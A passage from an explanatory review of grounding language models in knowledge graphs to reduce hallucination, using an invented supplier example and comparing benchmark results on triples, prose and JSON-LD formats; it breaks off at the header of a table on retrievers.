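# Grounding language models in knowledge graphs to reduce hallucination in decisions: evidence and limits

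## Knowledge graphs, prompts and hallucination

A large language model is a program, trained on a great deal of text, that continues any text it is given (the prompt). People use these models to answer questions and, increasingly, to help choose things like a treatment, a supplier or a legal argument. The models also produce fluent statements that are false or unsupported, which researchers call hallucinations. One remedy, called grounding, is to have other software look up relevant facts and add them to the prompt before the model answers, so that the model can base its answer on them. The facts may come from ordinary documents or from a knowledge graph, a store in which each entry links two things by a named relation, as in "Santiago, capital of, Chile".

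Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) fetches material and places it in the prompt. Versions that select the material through a graph are called GraphRAG. *Can Knowledge Graphs Reduce Hallucinations in LLMs?* (Agrawal, Kumarage and colleagues, 2023) surveys research that adds graphs to language models during training, while the model answers, and afterwards as a check on the output. Adding facts to the prompt is the easiest of these to try because it leaves the model unchanged.

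### How a model arrives at an answer

A model reads and writes in tokens, units of text that are often a piece of a word. From the tokens so far it computes a probability for every possible next token; the software picks one, appends it and repeats. Agrawal and colleagues write the probability of a whole text x, made of n tokens, as a product:

p(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

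"Budapest" is a likely continuation of "The capital of Hungary is" because of the text the model was trained on, and the formula has no term for whether a continuation is true. The software usually draws the next token at random according to these probabilities, so the same prompt can yield different answers on different runs.

A model's parametric knowledge is what it can recall with no facts supplied, so named because it is stored in the parameters, the numbers set by training. *That's Deprecated!* (2025), a paper on code generation, splits the prompt into background material c and a query q, and defines the parametric knowledge for q as whatever the model returns for q alone, whether right or wrong.

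The knowledge a model stores in its parameters also goes out of date. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, give the example that Argentina's men are football world champions, which was true from 2022 until Spain beat them in the 2026 final. A prompt can supply the new fact, but the model may still answer from memory. They gave 31 models a false statement, such as that the capital of Poland is London, and then asked about the same fact. Larger models answered from memory more often. Rewording the question alone could change how often a model did so by 80 percentage points according to the paper's abstract, and by 95 according to its results section. These were open models of at most 32 billion parameters, some of them years old, so the figures may not carry over to the strongest current systems. The conflict between memory and prompt is well known. Augenstein (2026),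 in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, notes that models often ignore supplied material that contradicts what they learned in training. Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, could push models towards either source by shifting their internal state along a single direction. A model given a list of facts may therefore answer without using it.

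### Triples, ontologies and a purchase

In their tutorial *Knowledge Graphs*, Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues (2020) define a knowledge graph broadly, as a graph of data meant to gather and convey knowledge of the real world, with entities as nodes and relations as edges. They acknowledge that how to define the term remains contentious. An edge and the two nodes it connects form a triple, a single fact in the form subject, relation, object. Volunteers maintain Wikidata, a well-known public knowledge graph, and many companies keep private ones.

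A triple can express a single fact, such as "Santiago is the capital of Chile", but not a statement about a whole class, such as "all capitals are cities". Hogan and colleagues explain that a graph needs an ontology or a set of rules for this, which formally describes the kinds of entity and relation in a domain and what holds among them. Software can then deduce from the two statements that Santiago is a city. Dong (2023), in *Generations of Knowledge Graphs*, describes the ontology as the schema that individual facts follow and notes that it can be part of the graph.

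An invented case shows the pieces at work. A buyer needs part V20, and V20 requires certificate C7. Two firms, Alder and Birch, supply the part. Alder is cheaper, but its certificate has lapsed; only Birch holds a valid one. In prose, the buyer's records run:

> Part V20 requires certificate C7. Alder supplies V20 for 40 euros and Birch for 55. Birch holds a valid C7.

The same facts as plain triples:

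```
(V20,   type,       Part)
(C7,    type,       Certificate)
(V20,   requires,   C7)
(Alder, type,       Supplier)
(Alder, supplies,   V20)
(Alder, priceEuro,  40)
(Birch, type,       Supplier)
(Birch, supplies,   V20)
(Birch, priceEuro,  55)
(Birch, holdsValid, C7)
```

And as JSON-LD, a web standard for writing linked data in JSON, the bracketed notation that much web software uses to exchange data:

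```json
{
  "@context": {
    "ex": "urn:example:",
    "requires": "ex:requires",
    "supplies": "ex:supplies",
    "priceEuro": "ex:priceEuro",
    "holdsValid": "ex:holdsValid"
  },
  "@graph": [
    { "@id": "ex:V20", "@type": "ex:Part",
      "requires": { "@id": "ex:C7", "@type": "ex:Certificate" } },
    { "@id": "ex:Alder", "@type": "ex:Supplier",
      "supplies": { "@id": "ex:V20" }, "priceEuro": 40 },
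    { "@id": "ex:Birch", "@type": "ex:Supplier",
      "supplies": { "@id": "ex:V20" }, "priceEuro": 55,
      "holdsValid": { "@id": "ex:C7" } }
  ]
}
```

Turning part of a graph into a string like any of these is called serialisation. In the JSON-LD version, `@context` maps each short name to a full identifier, so `holdsValid` stands for `urn:example:holdsValid`. `@id` gives an entity's identifier. The V20 that Alder supplies and the V20 that Birch supplies have the same identifier, so they are the same part. `@type` gives the kind of entity, and `@graph` gathers several entities into one document. *JSON-LD 1.1* (Sporny, Longley and colleagues, 2020) uses unambiguous identifiers because two sources of ordinary JSON may use the same key for different things. The *JSON-LD 1.1* page from Dublin Core, which maintains metadata standards, lists Verifiable Credentials, a format for digital certificates,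 among the common uses, so a real C7 might well arrive in this form.

All of this describes what happens when software parses the block. For example, a JSON-LD processor ignores any key that `@context` does not map. A language model receives the whole block as tokens, including the unmapped keys, and does not look up an identifier's definition unless it has a tool to do so. Whether the notation helps a model has to be tested experimentally.

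### False statements and unsupported statements

"Hallucination" covers two kinds of failure. In their survey *Large Language Models Hallucination*, Alansari and Luqman (2025) distinguish factuality (agreement with the world) from faithfulness (agreement with the input and its instructions). In one of their examples, a model correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* but adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797, a date that may be right but is not in the source text.

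Suppose that Alder raised its price to 45 euros yesterday and nobody has updated the graph. Suppose also that Birch has its factory in Leeds, which the graph does not record. Four statements then fall into four different boxes:

| Statement in the answer | Supported by the supplied facts | True of the world |
|---|---|---|
| Birch holds a valid C7. | yes | yes |
| Alder charges 40 euros. | yes | no |
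| Birch has its factory in Leeds. | no | yes |
| Alder holds a valid C7. | no | no |

Grounding directly affects whether the graph supports a model's statements. It makes those statements more accurate only to the extent that the graph is correct. If the graph contains an outdated price and the model repeats it, a study that counts unsupported statements will not count that as an error.

### From the buyer's question to an answer

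Suppose the buyer asks which supplier holds the certificate that V20 requires. The answer is two hops (steps along a relation) away, from V20 to C7 and then from C7 to Birch. Those two triples form the answer path. The other eight are distractors, which are supplied facts that lie off the path.

The software begins by matching the things in the question to entries in the graph. In *VArify*, Lee, Lam and colleagues (2026) describe how this goes wrong in a system for food scientists built on a graph mined from more than 155,000 papers. A model first rewrites the question to suit the graph, which can change the user's meaning. For example, "Is there evidence that honey helps with cough?" becomes a question about chemicals in honey that correlate negatively with cough. A text search then takes the closest name for each entity, however poor the match. When asked why spinach is good for gout, the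 system found gout but missed spinach. The buyer's software could make a similar error by matching Alder to another firm of that name.

The next step is to choose a subgraph, the part of the graph that bears on the question. To do this, a model often has to guess the names of the graph's relations. *STEM* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about which airport to fly into for Rome. The graph links Rome to its airports by a relation called "nearby airports", so a search for "fly into" returns nothing. Empty results commonly come from wrong entity values, impossible paths, overly strict filters or invented relation names, according to *VeriCypher* (2025). A partial result is harder to notice. If the search starts from the two suppliers and never reaches what V20 requires, it returns both prices but leaves out the fact that should determine the decision.

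The next step, serialising the subgraph into a string, can drop information. Wikidata, for example, identifies relations by codes, and some serialisers print "P17" instead of "country". If the string is longer than the context window, the maximum number of tokens a model can take in at once, some facts never reach the model.

The prompt also needs a grounding instruction, a sentence that tells the model what to do with the facts. Canedo (2026), in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, compares a strict wording, "answer the question using only the provided facts", with a permissive one that invites the model to add its own knowledge. When the answer path is missing, a model that obeys the strict wording has to decline, even if it could have answered correctly from memory. With the permissive wording, the model may fill the gap from memory, and the user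 cannot tell.

Even when given the right facts, the model can leave one out, misread a relation, mix facts from the graph with facts from its training, or add a claim of its own when it generates its answer. Lee and colleagues list all four errors.

As a last step, Canedo checks the evidence by having the model cite the triples it used and computing the share that occur in the supplied subgraph. This catches invented triples but not errors in the graph itself. It also cannot show that the model used the triples it cited, since a model can recall an answer and attach plausible triples afterwards. Human checking has limits too. When six people with food-science experience tried VArify, they could not check information that was missing from both the retrieved facts and their own knowledge.

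To measure how often each step fails, Yu and colleagues sorted their system's results on WebQSP, a standard set of questions over the public knowledge graph Freebase, by whether the retrieved subgraph was correct and whether the answer was correct.

| | Answer right | Answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Subgraph right | 83.01% | 4.12% |
| Subgraph wrong | 7.34% | 5.53% |

Of the wrong answers, 57% followed a faulty subgraph. The model erred in about 5% of cases with the right subgraph and in 43% with the wrong one. In 7.34% of all cases, it answered correctly despite faulty retrieval. These make up about one in twelve correct answers, and Yu and colleagues attribute them largely to parametric knowledge. Freebase covers famous people and places, whereas the model would have no such knowledge of a company's supplier records to fall back on.

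On harder questions, reasoning errors are more common than fabrication. *GraphRunner* (2025) reports error rates on 1,740 questions for two systems that search a graph in several steps. In the older system, Graph-CoT, 14.1% of responses contained a fabricated step or answer, 34.0% contained a reasoning error, and 5.2% failed because the input exceeded the context window. GraphRunner, which checks its search plan against the graph before carrying it out, reduced fabrication to 7.8%, but reasoning errors only to 29.9%. Checking the plan exposes relations that do not exist in the graph, but it does much less to prevent the model from combining real facts incorrectly.

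### Why structure might help, and why it might not

One argument for knowledge graphs is that they are explicit. A triple states which relation holds between which two things, where a sentence may leave a pronoun or a clause to interpret, and an identifier specifies which Alder is meant. Lavrinovics, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Graphs, Large Language Models, and Hallucinations*, also argue that a reader can trace an output back to the triples it came from if the triples are correct and the model uses them effectively. Graphs are also easy to update. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, liken a graph in this role to an open book. When Birch's certificate lapses, someone can delete one triple without retraining the model.

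That last argument is strongest for graphs that people or databases maintain. It is weaker for the many GraphRAG systems in which a language model extracts the graph from documents. Wang and colleagues cite a measurement of 281 minutes to index a million tokens with GPT-4, and report that most systems rely on static snapshots and rebuild the whole graph after even minor changes. Newer methods update a graph piece by piece, using a fraction of the resources.

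The supplier block already illustrates some of the doubts. A triple joins exactly two things, but the price of 40 euros belongs to Alder and V20 together. The block attaches it to Alder alone, which becomes a problem as soon as Alder sells a second part. Adding an entity for the offer, with links to supplier, part and price, fixes this. Hogan and colleagues do the same for flights between two Chilean cities, because a plain edge cannot record the airline. `holdsValid` also omits the date on which it stops being true. A paragraph in a contract would probably have included both that date and the part to which the price applies.

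Gaps are a worse problem. The ten triples contain nothing about Alder's certificate. In graphs of this kind, incomplete information appears only as a missing edge, which may mean that Alder has no valid certificate or that nobody entered it. The buyer in the story knows which is true, but the triples alone do not give a model enough information to distinguish the two cases.

Structured formats can also take more tokens than prose. In Canedo's material, fifty triples took 644 tokens on average as prose and 1,642 as JSON-LD, and large graphs strain any context window. Lavrinovics and colleagues add that errors can enter at every extra stage in which a language model extracts, selects or verifies facts. Readers may also trust structured evidence too much. Lee and colleagues saw signs of this in a preliminary study, though its five participants are too few to prove much. Such over-trust would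 undercut the hope that tracing makes errors easier to find.

### Answering a question and making a decision

The graph contains the answer to "Which supplier holds the certificate that V20 requires?" but not to "From whom should we buy?" To decide that, the buyer needs a list of options, which may include waiting for Alder to renew or redesigning the product to avoid V20. The buyer also needs to know the rules, such as whether C7 is a legal requirement or a preference that a manager can waive. Finally, the buyer has to weigh the extra 15 euros a piece against a halted production line or a lawsuit, so the price matters here even though it was a distractor for the first question.

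*The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) proposes an ontology of who and what may decide, and sketches it in JSON-LD, using `@id` and `@type` much as above. The sketch gives builders a starting point but includes no test of whether decisions improve. It shows that a graph can hold rules and powers alongside facts, if somebody writes them down.

The two tasks also fail differently. Alansari and Luqman observe that models hallucinate less often when they select from a few fixed options than when they write freely. A model that must reply "Alder" or "Birch" cannot invent a third firm, but it can still choose badly. If Birch is the better choice, "Buy from Alder, because Alder charges 40 euros and Birch 55" is a bad decision even though it uses only supplied facts. A model that ignores the facts and picks at random will choose Birch half the time. Evidence that a method reduces hallucination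 is therefore only indirect evidence that it improves decisions, and vice versa.

### How studies score an answer

Most experiments use questions with a known set of correct answers. For the question about Rome, Yu and colleagues list two airports, Ciampino and Fiumicino. Exact match gives 1 if the model returns precisely that set and 0 otherwise. Hit gives 1 if at least one correct answer appears; a common variant, Hit@1, looks only at the model's first answer. F1 gives partial credit. It combines precision, the share of returned answers that are correct, with recall, the share of correct answers that the model returned:

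F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Model's answer | Exact match | Hit | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ciampino, Fiumicino | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ciampino | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Ciampino, Fiumicino, Malpensa | 0 | 1 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Malpensa | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Some studies, including Canedo's, compute F1 over the words in an answer rather than over whole items, so a partly correct name gets partial credit. Scores are comparable only between studies that use the same counting method.

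The three scores don't measure where an answer came from, so a correct airport counts the same whether the model recalled it from training or read it from the graph. They also don't measure the consequences of an error. If the buyer's model had named both Alder and Birch as holders of the certificate, it would have earned a Hit of 1 and an F1 of 0.67, but the buyer would have believed both suppliers were qualified and ordered from the cheaper one.

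## Tests of format: triples, prose and JSON-LD

The buyer's records appear above as prose, plain triples and JSON-LD. To test whether a model does better with one format than another, researchers present the same facts in each format and ask the same question.

### Shuffled triples against written documents

Dai, Hua and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Better Understand Knowledge Graphs Than We Thought*, compared triples with text that people had written. They took 800 Wikipedia texts from DocRED, a dataset in which annotators have recorded the relations in each text as triples. The model received either the text or its triples in random order, and then a question. They repeated the test on biomedical abstracts from ChemDisGene, whose triples a team of biologists had curated. The scores are percentages of exact matches:

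| Model | Hops | Wikipedia, text | Wikipedia, triples | Biomedical, text | Biomedical, triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1 | 55.25 | 73.38 | 43.47 | 57.54 |
| ChatGPT | 2 | 14.25 | 19.88 | 7.05 | 9.80 |
| ChatGPT | 3 | 14.00 | 18.25 | 5.70 | 7.57 |
| GPT-4 | 1 | 59.16 | 75.48 | 46.69 | 60.89 |
| GPT-4 | 2 | 19.37 | 22.96 | 10.52 | 14.66 |
| GPT-4 | 3 | 17.68 | 25.27 | 8.06 | 19.71 |

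Three other models showed the same pattern, so triples did better in all thirty comparisons. Multi-hop reasoning remained poor even with triples, with GPT-4 missing three quarters of the three-hop questions on Wikipedia. These models are now several generations old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest.

The comparison is also confounded because Dai and colleagues built the questions from the annotated triples. They traced paths of one, two or three hops through each text's triples, filled the entities into question templates and had ChatGPT reword the result. The triples therefore always contained the answer path. They contained little else, because the annotators had left out everything that was not a relation between two entities.

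Suppose the only record of Birch's certificate is an email: "Following last month's audit, the Leeds people have had their C7 renewed, so we can drop the waiver." To answer from the email, a model has to work out that "the Leeds people" are Birch and that a renewed certificate is a valid one. If it receives `(Birch, holdsValid, C7)` instead, a person has already done that work. The experiment therefore shows that a model answers better when a person has already interpreted the document. The scoring also favours triples, because an answer counts as wrong if the text supports it but no annotator recorded it.

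Another experiment in the same paper avoids this problem. Dai and colleagues started from Wikidata and wrote each subgraph as shuffled triples, as chains of triples that share an entity, as sentences made by fixed rules, and as fluent text from a model trained to turn data into prose. Every version came from the same triples, so extraction gave no format an advantage. On about 4,000 questions, ChatGPT and two sizes of the open model Vicuna did best with shuffled triples and generally worse as the text became more fluent. The format affected performance more than the size of the subgraph did.

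The fluent text may have lost or garbled facts in the conversion, a concern that led Dai and colleagues to run the test with human-written documents. Rule-made sentences are less prone to this problem, and they also did worse than triples. That is the paper's best evidence that the notation itself helped, at least for those models. Canedo tested six newer models and found no such advantage. His prose simply joined the parts of each triple ("Sungkyunkwan University country South Korea"), and it scored about the same as tables and three more technical notations. Such text is very different from an email or a Wikipedia article, though researchers call all of them prose.

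### Syntax, names and extraction

"Structure" can mean three things in these experiments. The first is syntax, which is the brackets, commas and keywords around the facts. The second is readable relation names, such as "country" where a graph might use a code like P17. The third is prior extraction, where somebody has already turned documents into separate facts and perhaps picked out the relevant ones.

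The syntax, the names used, and whether facts have been extracted from the source text can each change without the others. Rewriting `(Birch, holdsValid, C7)` in JSON changes the syntax. Replacing `holdsValid` with `P9` removes the readable name. Replacing the triple with the email it came from undoes the extraction. A test of "structured" against "unstructured" input may change all three at once, so a system's builder can learn little from its result about what to copy.

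### KG-LLM-Bench

Markowitz, Galiya and colleagues (2025), in *KG-LLM-Bench*, held extraction constant. They sampled subgraphs of 200 edges from a Wikidata-based graph of historical countries and wrote each in five formats. The prompt told the model to rely exclusively on the graph. There were five tasks with 100 questions each:

- decide whether a given triple is in the graph, where half of the triples are altered ones that are not;
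- count an entity's relations of one type, such as Uruguay's diplomatic relations;
- count how many of an entity's neighbours have a certain property;
- find the entity with the most edges coming in, going out or in total;
- find the shortest path between two entities.

Three of the formats are compact: a list of edges, and JSON and YAML versions that gather everything about an entity under its name. The other two are JSON-LD and Turtle, which both write RDF, the data model behind linked data. In the style of the benchmark, Birch's certificate would be `(Birch, holds valid, C7)` in the list of edges and `"Birch": {"holds valid": ["C7"]}` in plain JSON. In JSON-LD it would take three entries:

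```json
{ "@id": "ex:R1", "type": "rdf:Property", "label": "holds valid" },
{ "@id": "ex:2", "type": "ex:Supplier", "label": "Birch",
  "ex:R1": [ { "@id": "ex:201" } ] },
{ "@id": "ex:201", "type": "ex:Certificate", "label": "C7" }
```

To get the fact, a model has to find Birch's entry, then look up what `ex:R1` and `ex:201` stand for. The benchmark's designers chose to use these codes. JSON-LD also allows readable keys, as the supplier block in the previous section shows.

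Averaged over seven models, the share of exactly correct answers was:

| Format | Triple present? | Count relations | Count neighbours | Most edges | Shortest path | Mean | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSON | 0.907 | 0.481 | 0.529 | 0.123 | 0.053 | 0.419 | 4,505 |
| List of edges | 0.927 | 0.436 | 0.499 | 0.144 | 0.054 | 0.412 | 2,645 |
| YAML | 0.897 | 0.457 | 0.511 | 0.107 | 0.057 | 0.406 | 2,903 |
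| Turtle | 0.791 | 0.364 | 0.356 | 0.126 | 0.106 | 0.349 | 8,171 |
| JSON-LD | 0.786 | 0.376 | 0.323 | 0.120 | 0.106 | 0.342 | 13,503 |

The compact formats performed too similarly to rank with any confidence, but the linked-data formats did clearly worse. Errors rose from 9% with JSON to 21% with JSON-LD on the task closest to ordinary grounding, which is checking whether a fact is present.

Most of that increase came from the weaker models. GPT-4o mini's score fell from 0.95 to 0.67 and Llama 3.3 70B's from 0.98 to 0.76, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the two best models in the study, went only from 0.99 to 0.98. On this task, the choice of JSON-LD would have mattered much more to a builder using one of the weaker models of that period than to one using Claude.

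JSON-LD also took five times as many tokens as the list of edges, which matters more as a graph approaches the limit of the context window. The ratio depends on how the serialiser is written. Canedo's JSON-LD, which put each label next to its identifier and left out the separate entries, took only about two and a half times as many tokens as his prose.

Markowitz and colleagues suggest that the linked-data formats did badly because their encoding is harder to parse, and that their extra length may have made this worse. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because JSON-LD differs from plain JSON in syntax, length and the placement of readable names. Canedo's results are evidence against length as the main cause, because N-Triples, the longest of his seven formats, scored among the best.

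### Why grouping helps with counting

Plain JSON had its clearest lead over the list of edges in the two counting tasks. The JSON shows "diplomatic relation" once under Uruguay, followed by the other countries, so the model only has to count one list. The list of edges repeats the subject and relation on every line. It did best at finding the entity with the most edges, and Markowitz and colleagues point out that in this format the right answer is also the name that occurs most often.

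Grouping edges helps only with questions about the edges that are grouped. All five formats put an entity's outgoing edges together and leave the incoming ones scattered, and the models found the entity with the most outgoing edges much more easily than the one with the most incoming edges. In the supplier graph, "How many parts does Alder supply?" would be easier than "How many firms supply V20?", though the two look equally simple to a buyer. Frey, Meyer and colleagues (2023) reported a related mistake in *Benchmarking the Abilities of Large Language Models for RDF Knowledge Graph Creation*. They asked which person in a small network was known by the most others, and on the smallest network GPT-3.5 consistently named the person who knew the most others.

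Turtle and JSON-LD also group by subject, yet counting was less accurate with them than with the ungrouped list. Their identifiers, their length or both outweighed any benefit from grouping.

No format made counting reliable. When the correct count was one, the models were right more than 80% of the time. Accuracy stayed above 50% for counts up to four, then soon dropped to around 10% for larger counts. A database query counts exactly, so when a decision depends on a total, such as how many qualified suppliers are left, the total should come from a query rather than from a model reading a list.

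### The exception for Nova Pro

Markowitz and colleagues list JSON-LD, the lowest-scoring format overall, as the best format for Amazon's Nova Pro, the only one of the seven models for which it ranked first. Its lead was small, at 0.463 to 0.456 for the next formats, averaged over the runs with real and invented country names. With real names alone, plain JSON was slightly ahead, at 0.474 to 0.470.

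JSON-LD's overall lead over plain JSON for Nova Pro comes entirely from the shortest-path task. The model found the path in 42% of cases with JSON-LD and real names and in 17% with plain JSON, but plain JSON was ahead on the other four tasks combined. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best with Turtle, also because of one task, finding the entity with the most edges.

The path result may not be due to chance alone. Several models wrote out their reasoning despite being told to give only the path, and exact match counts such answers as wrong. When Markowitz and colleagues scored those answers more leniently, Llama 3.3 70B also did very well at finding paths in JSON-LD and Turtle. The researchers suspect a more fundamental reason but do not identify one. One possible reason is that both the task and the format require following identifiers from entry to entry, so the indirection that makes a single fact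 harder to read may make a chain easier to trace. Nobody has tested this explanation, but it would be worth testing because many decisions depend on chains, such as from a part to its certificate to a supplier.

### Invented country names

The models' training data surely covered the countries in the graph, so Markowitz and colleagues repeated every test with made-up country names. The mean score was 0.385 with real names and 0.383 with invented ones. The format results therefore measure how well the models use the supplied graph, with little contribution from training data.

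The questions explain much of this, because each is about a sample of 200 edges. Remembering how many neighbours France has doesn't help a model if the sample includes only some of them. Memory may even have reduced accuracy at finding the entity with the most edges, which rose from 0.124 to 0.155 under invented names, perhaps because the models had been guessing well-known countries. The test does not show that models ignore an answer they remember, and the work on conflicts between memory and prompt described earlier suggests that they often don't.

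The benchmark also uses only one graph, at one size, and its framework cannot handle numbers or dates. It therefore could not include Alder's price or certificate expiry date, the two facts on which the buyer's decision depends.

### Turtle against JSON-LD with the same names

Meyer, Frey and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-KG-Bench 3.0*, come closer to testing syntax alone. Their benchmark builds on an earlier one by Frey and colleagues that used only Turtle. The new version gives models the same small graphs in Turtle and in JSON-LD and asks them to trace a connection between two people, find the best-known person in a network, answer questions or repair a file with syntax errors. Both formats use the same RDF identifiers, which are mostly readable in the graph that Frey and colleagues print, such as `:anne`, `org:member` and `foaf:firstName`. A difference in scores should therefore come from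 the syntax or the length of the text.

About two thirds of the comparisons between JSON-LD and Turtle, six for each of 36 models, showed no significant difference. Models did better with JSON-LD in 41 comparisons and with Turtle in 29. Chance alone would produce around ten such differences in that many tests, so some are probably real, but the better format varied between models and sometimes between tasks for the same model. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for instance, did better with JSON-LD on one task and with Turtle on two others. Five of the ten proprietary models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-preview, showed no significant difference on any task.

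The significance tests leave out plain triples and prose, so they don't show whether either standard works better than a simpler format. Repairing broken files is also a different skill from answering from facts, and it has little to do with hallucination.

### Larger models and unfamiliar notation

In *Lost in Serialization*, Herbst, Karbevska and colleagues (2026) separate the syntax of a written graph from its node labels and the order of its edges. To test syntax, they kept the edge list the same and wrote it in their benchmark's default wording, as JSON, and as Python code for the graph libraries NetworkX and PyG. They tested six open models on 49 tasks with 100 graphs each.

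The largest, gpt-oss-120B, answered 88% correctly in every version except PyG, which did poorly in general. The standard deviation of each model's scores across the four versions, averaged over tasks, shows how much the notation mattered:

| Model | Standard deviation (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B | 3.45 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 5.41 |
| Qwen 7B | 5.86 |
| Qwen 3B | 5.98 |
| G1 3B | 9.69 |
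| G1 7B | 10.51 |

The G1 models are Qwen models with extra training on graph problems. That training made them more sensitive to notation, largely because of PyG, and on average they did best in the format they had trained on. A company that fine-tunes a small model on its own graph could see the same side effect, and might not notice it until someone changes the export format.

Shuffling an edge list also lowered scores, most of all for the G1 models. A sorted list mostly keeps an entity's neighbours together, but shuffling scatters them, so the model has to search the whole list. Scores fell much less for formats that list each entity's neighbours in one place.

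This seems to conflict with the success of shuffled triples in Dai and colleagues' tests, but the tasks differ. A factual question usually needs only a few triples, wherever they are in the list, while many of Herbst and colleagues' tasks involve the whole graph. Dai and colleagues also tried sorting the triples by relevance to the question. On KQAPro questions, sorting raised the smaller Vicuna model's score from 27.63% to 31.32% but lowered ChatGPT's from 54.03% to 52.29%.

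Herbst and colleagues' graphs are abstract, with numbered nodes and unlabelled edges, so a model has no relation names to interpret and no facts to remember or contradict. Their results are evidence of whether a model can follow a graph's notation, but only indirect evidence of whether it will misread a supplier's certificate.

*Structured Context Engineering for File-Native Agentic Systems* (McMillan, 2026) tested stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, on a task closer to office work. The models had to write database queries after looking up descriptions of the tables in YAML, Markdown, JSON or TOON, a compact notation designed for language models. Average accuracy ranged from 72.3% to 75.4% across formats, and the differences were not statistically significant. The choice of model affected accuracy far more. The gap between the best and worst format was at most 5.4 percentage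 points for the three strongest models and between 9.8 and 20.1 points for the five open models.

McMillan also found that a compact notation can increase token use. TOON files were about 25% smaller than YAML files, yet the models used 38% more tokens with them on average. The models searched the files with text patterns, and some tried several patterns from familiar formats before finding one that matched TOON. Each match also returned denser text. Token counts for a fixed prompt, like those of Markowitz and colleagues, may therefore not predict how many tokens a model uses when it searches for facts itself. However, McMillan's files described tables and columns, and contained no facts for the model to repeat or distort.

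### Which experiments isolate what

| Comparison | Syntax | Readable names | Prior extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues: documents or triples | differs | differs | differs |
| Dai and colleagues: triples or rule-made sentences | differs | much the same | same |
| Markowitz and colleagues: list of edges or JSON | differs | same | same |
| Markowitz and colleagues: JSON or JSON-LD | differs | differs | same |
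| Canedo: JSON-LD or prose | differs | differs | same |
| Meyer and colleagues: Turtle or JSON-LD | differs | same | same |
| Herbst and colleagues: wording, JSON or code | differs | no names | same |
| McMillan: YAML, Markdown, JSON or TOON | differs | same | same |

When the names and the extracted facts stay the same, syntax has small or inconsistent effects on capable models. Small and specially trained models are more sensitive to it, and the older models in Dai and colleagues' rewriting test performed better with triples. The large differences appear when something besides syntax also changes. Models performed much worse with documents than with triples when annotators had extracted the facts for the triples, and worse with JSON-LD than with simpler formats when the JSON-LD used identifiers in place of relation names.

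Canedo's version of JSON-LD was at a disadvantage because it gave only Wikidata's codes for relations, with no key. A model had to rely on its training to interpret P166 as "award received". JSON-LD and RDF/XML were the only two formats with bare codes, and they scored lowest. But the spread in scores across formats shrank from 0.234 on one-hop questions to 0.036 on three-hop questions.

No experiment here changes only the names or only the extraction. To isolate the names, Canedo proposes comparing JSON-LD and prose, each written with readable relations and with bare codes, but he did not run that test. To isolate the extraction, one could write the annotated facts from a Wikipedia text as ordinary sentences and compare them with the full text. Either experiment would take little work. Until someone runs the first, the low scores for JSON-LD are weak evidence about a block like the buyer's,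 which uses the readable names `requires` and `holdsValid`. JSON-LD embedded in web pages is a different case because it accompanies the text.

The experiments also don't test decisions, such as choosing between Alder and Birch. They test whether a model can identify what a graph contains, count a node's edges or work out which query to write. The evidence favours a simple precaution for builders whose data is already in JSON-LD. They can keep the JSON-LD in the database, where other software can use its identifiers, and have a short program write the selected facts into the prompt as plain triples or JSON with readable names.

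## Tests of content: which facts are supplied and how the model is told to use them

In the format experiments, the model received the facts it needed. Software that searches a large graph may miss some of those facts or return them with dozens of others. Canedo, whose format results appear above, also varied which facts the models received and the prompt's instructions for using them.

Canedo took 125 questions about Wikidata, 82 from the LC-QuAD 2.0 benchmark and 43 from QALD-10, and gave them to six models: GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 from Anthropic, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash from Google. Each question comes with a correct database query, which he used to work out the answer path. He then added neighbouring facts, usually up to 50 triples in all, and wrote the result in one of seven formats, including JSON-LD. His 16 experiments comprise 30,841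 trials. His scores below are F1 values.

### Unrelated facts around the answer path

In the main test, every prompt contained 50 triples, including the answer path. At first, the other triples were further facts about the things in the question. Canedo then replaced a quarter, half and finally all of those facts with triples from a different question. In the buyer example, this would mean keeping `(V20, requires, C7)` and `(Birch, holdsValid, C7)` but replacing the suppliers' prices with facts about a university.

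Replacing all the surrounding facts left about half the context unrelated to the question and changed F1 by +0.003 (95% confidence interval -0.019 to +0.031). Models might have ignored the context when they could answer without it, which would hide an effect, but F1 did not fall on the 48 questions that no model could answer unaided either (+0.015, 95% confidence interval -0.035 to +0.066). The share of cited triples that were in the prompt fell slightly, from 91.4% to 88.8%.

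The test was easier than "half the context is wrong" suggests. The answer path averaged 23 of the 50 triples, so useful facts made up nearly half of the prompt on average. The replacement facts were also about unrelated things, and a model can dismiss a fact about a university more easily than a record that Alder holds a valid C6.

Canedo's test of subgraph size is relevant to that second point because it added facts from the question's own surroundings. On the 77 questions that all three sizes shared, F1 was 0.752 with the answer path alone, 0.737 with 25 triples and 0.730 with 50, and none of the differences was statistically significant. His first analysis had suggested that the path alone did worst, at 0.591 against 0.737 with 25 triples, but his software had skipped some questions at some sizes, leaving the 25-triple runs with easier ones. Adding unrelated facts to go from 50 to 200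 triples raised F1 by 0.007. The four models in the replacement test and the six in the size test coped well with facts they didn't need, provided that the answer path was included.

### Real retrievers and missing facts

Canedo used no retriever, and he tested only a complete answer path or none at all. Cattaneo, Luschi and Justus (2025), in *Ground-Truth Subgraphs for Better Training and Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Augmented LLMs*, cover the ground in between. They had a language model write questions over Wikidata, recorded exactly which triples each one needs, and ran six retrievers on 1,622 test questions. GPT-5 mini answered from whatever each retriever found. Four of the six show the pattern:

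| Retriever | Needed triples found | Retrieved triples that were needed | Questions with a correct answer |
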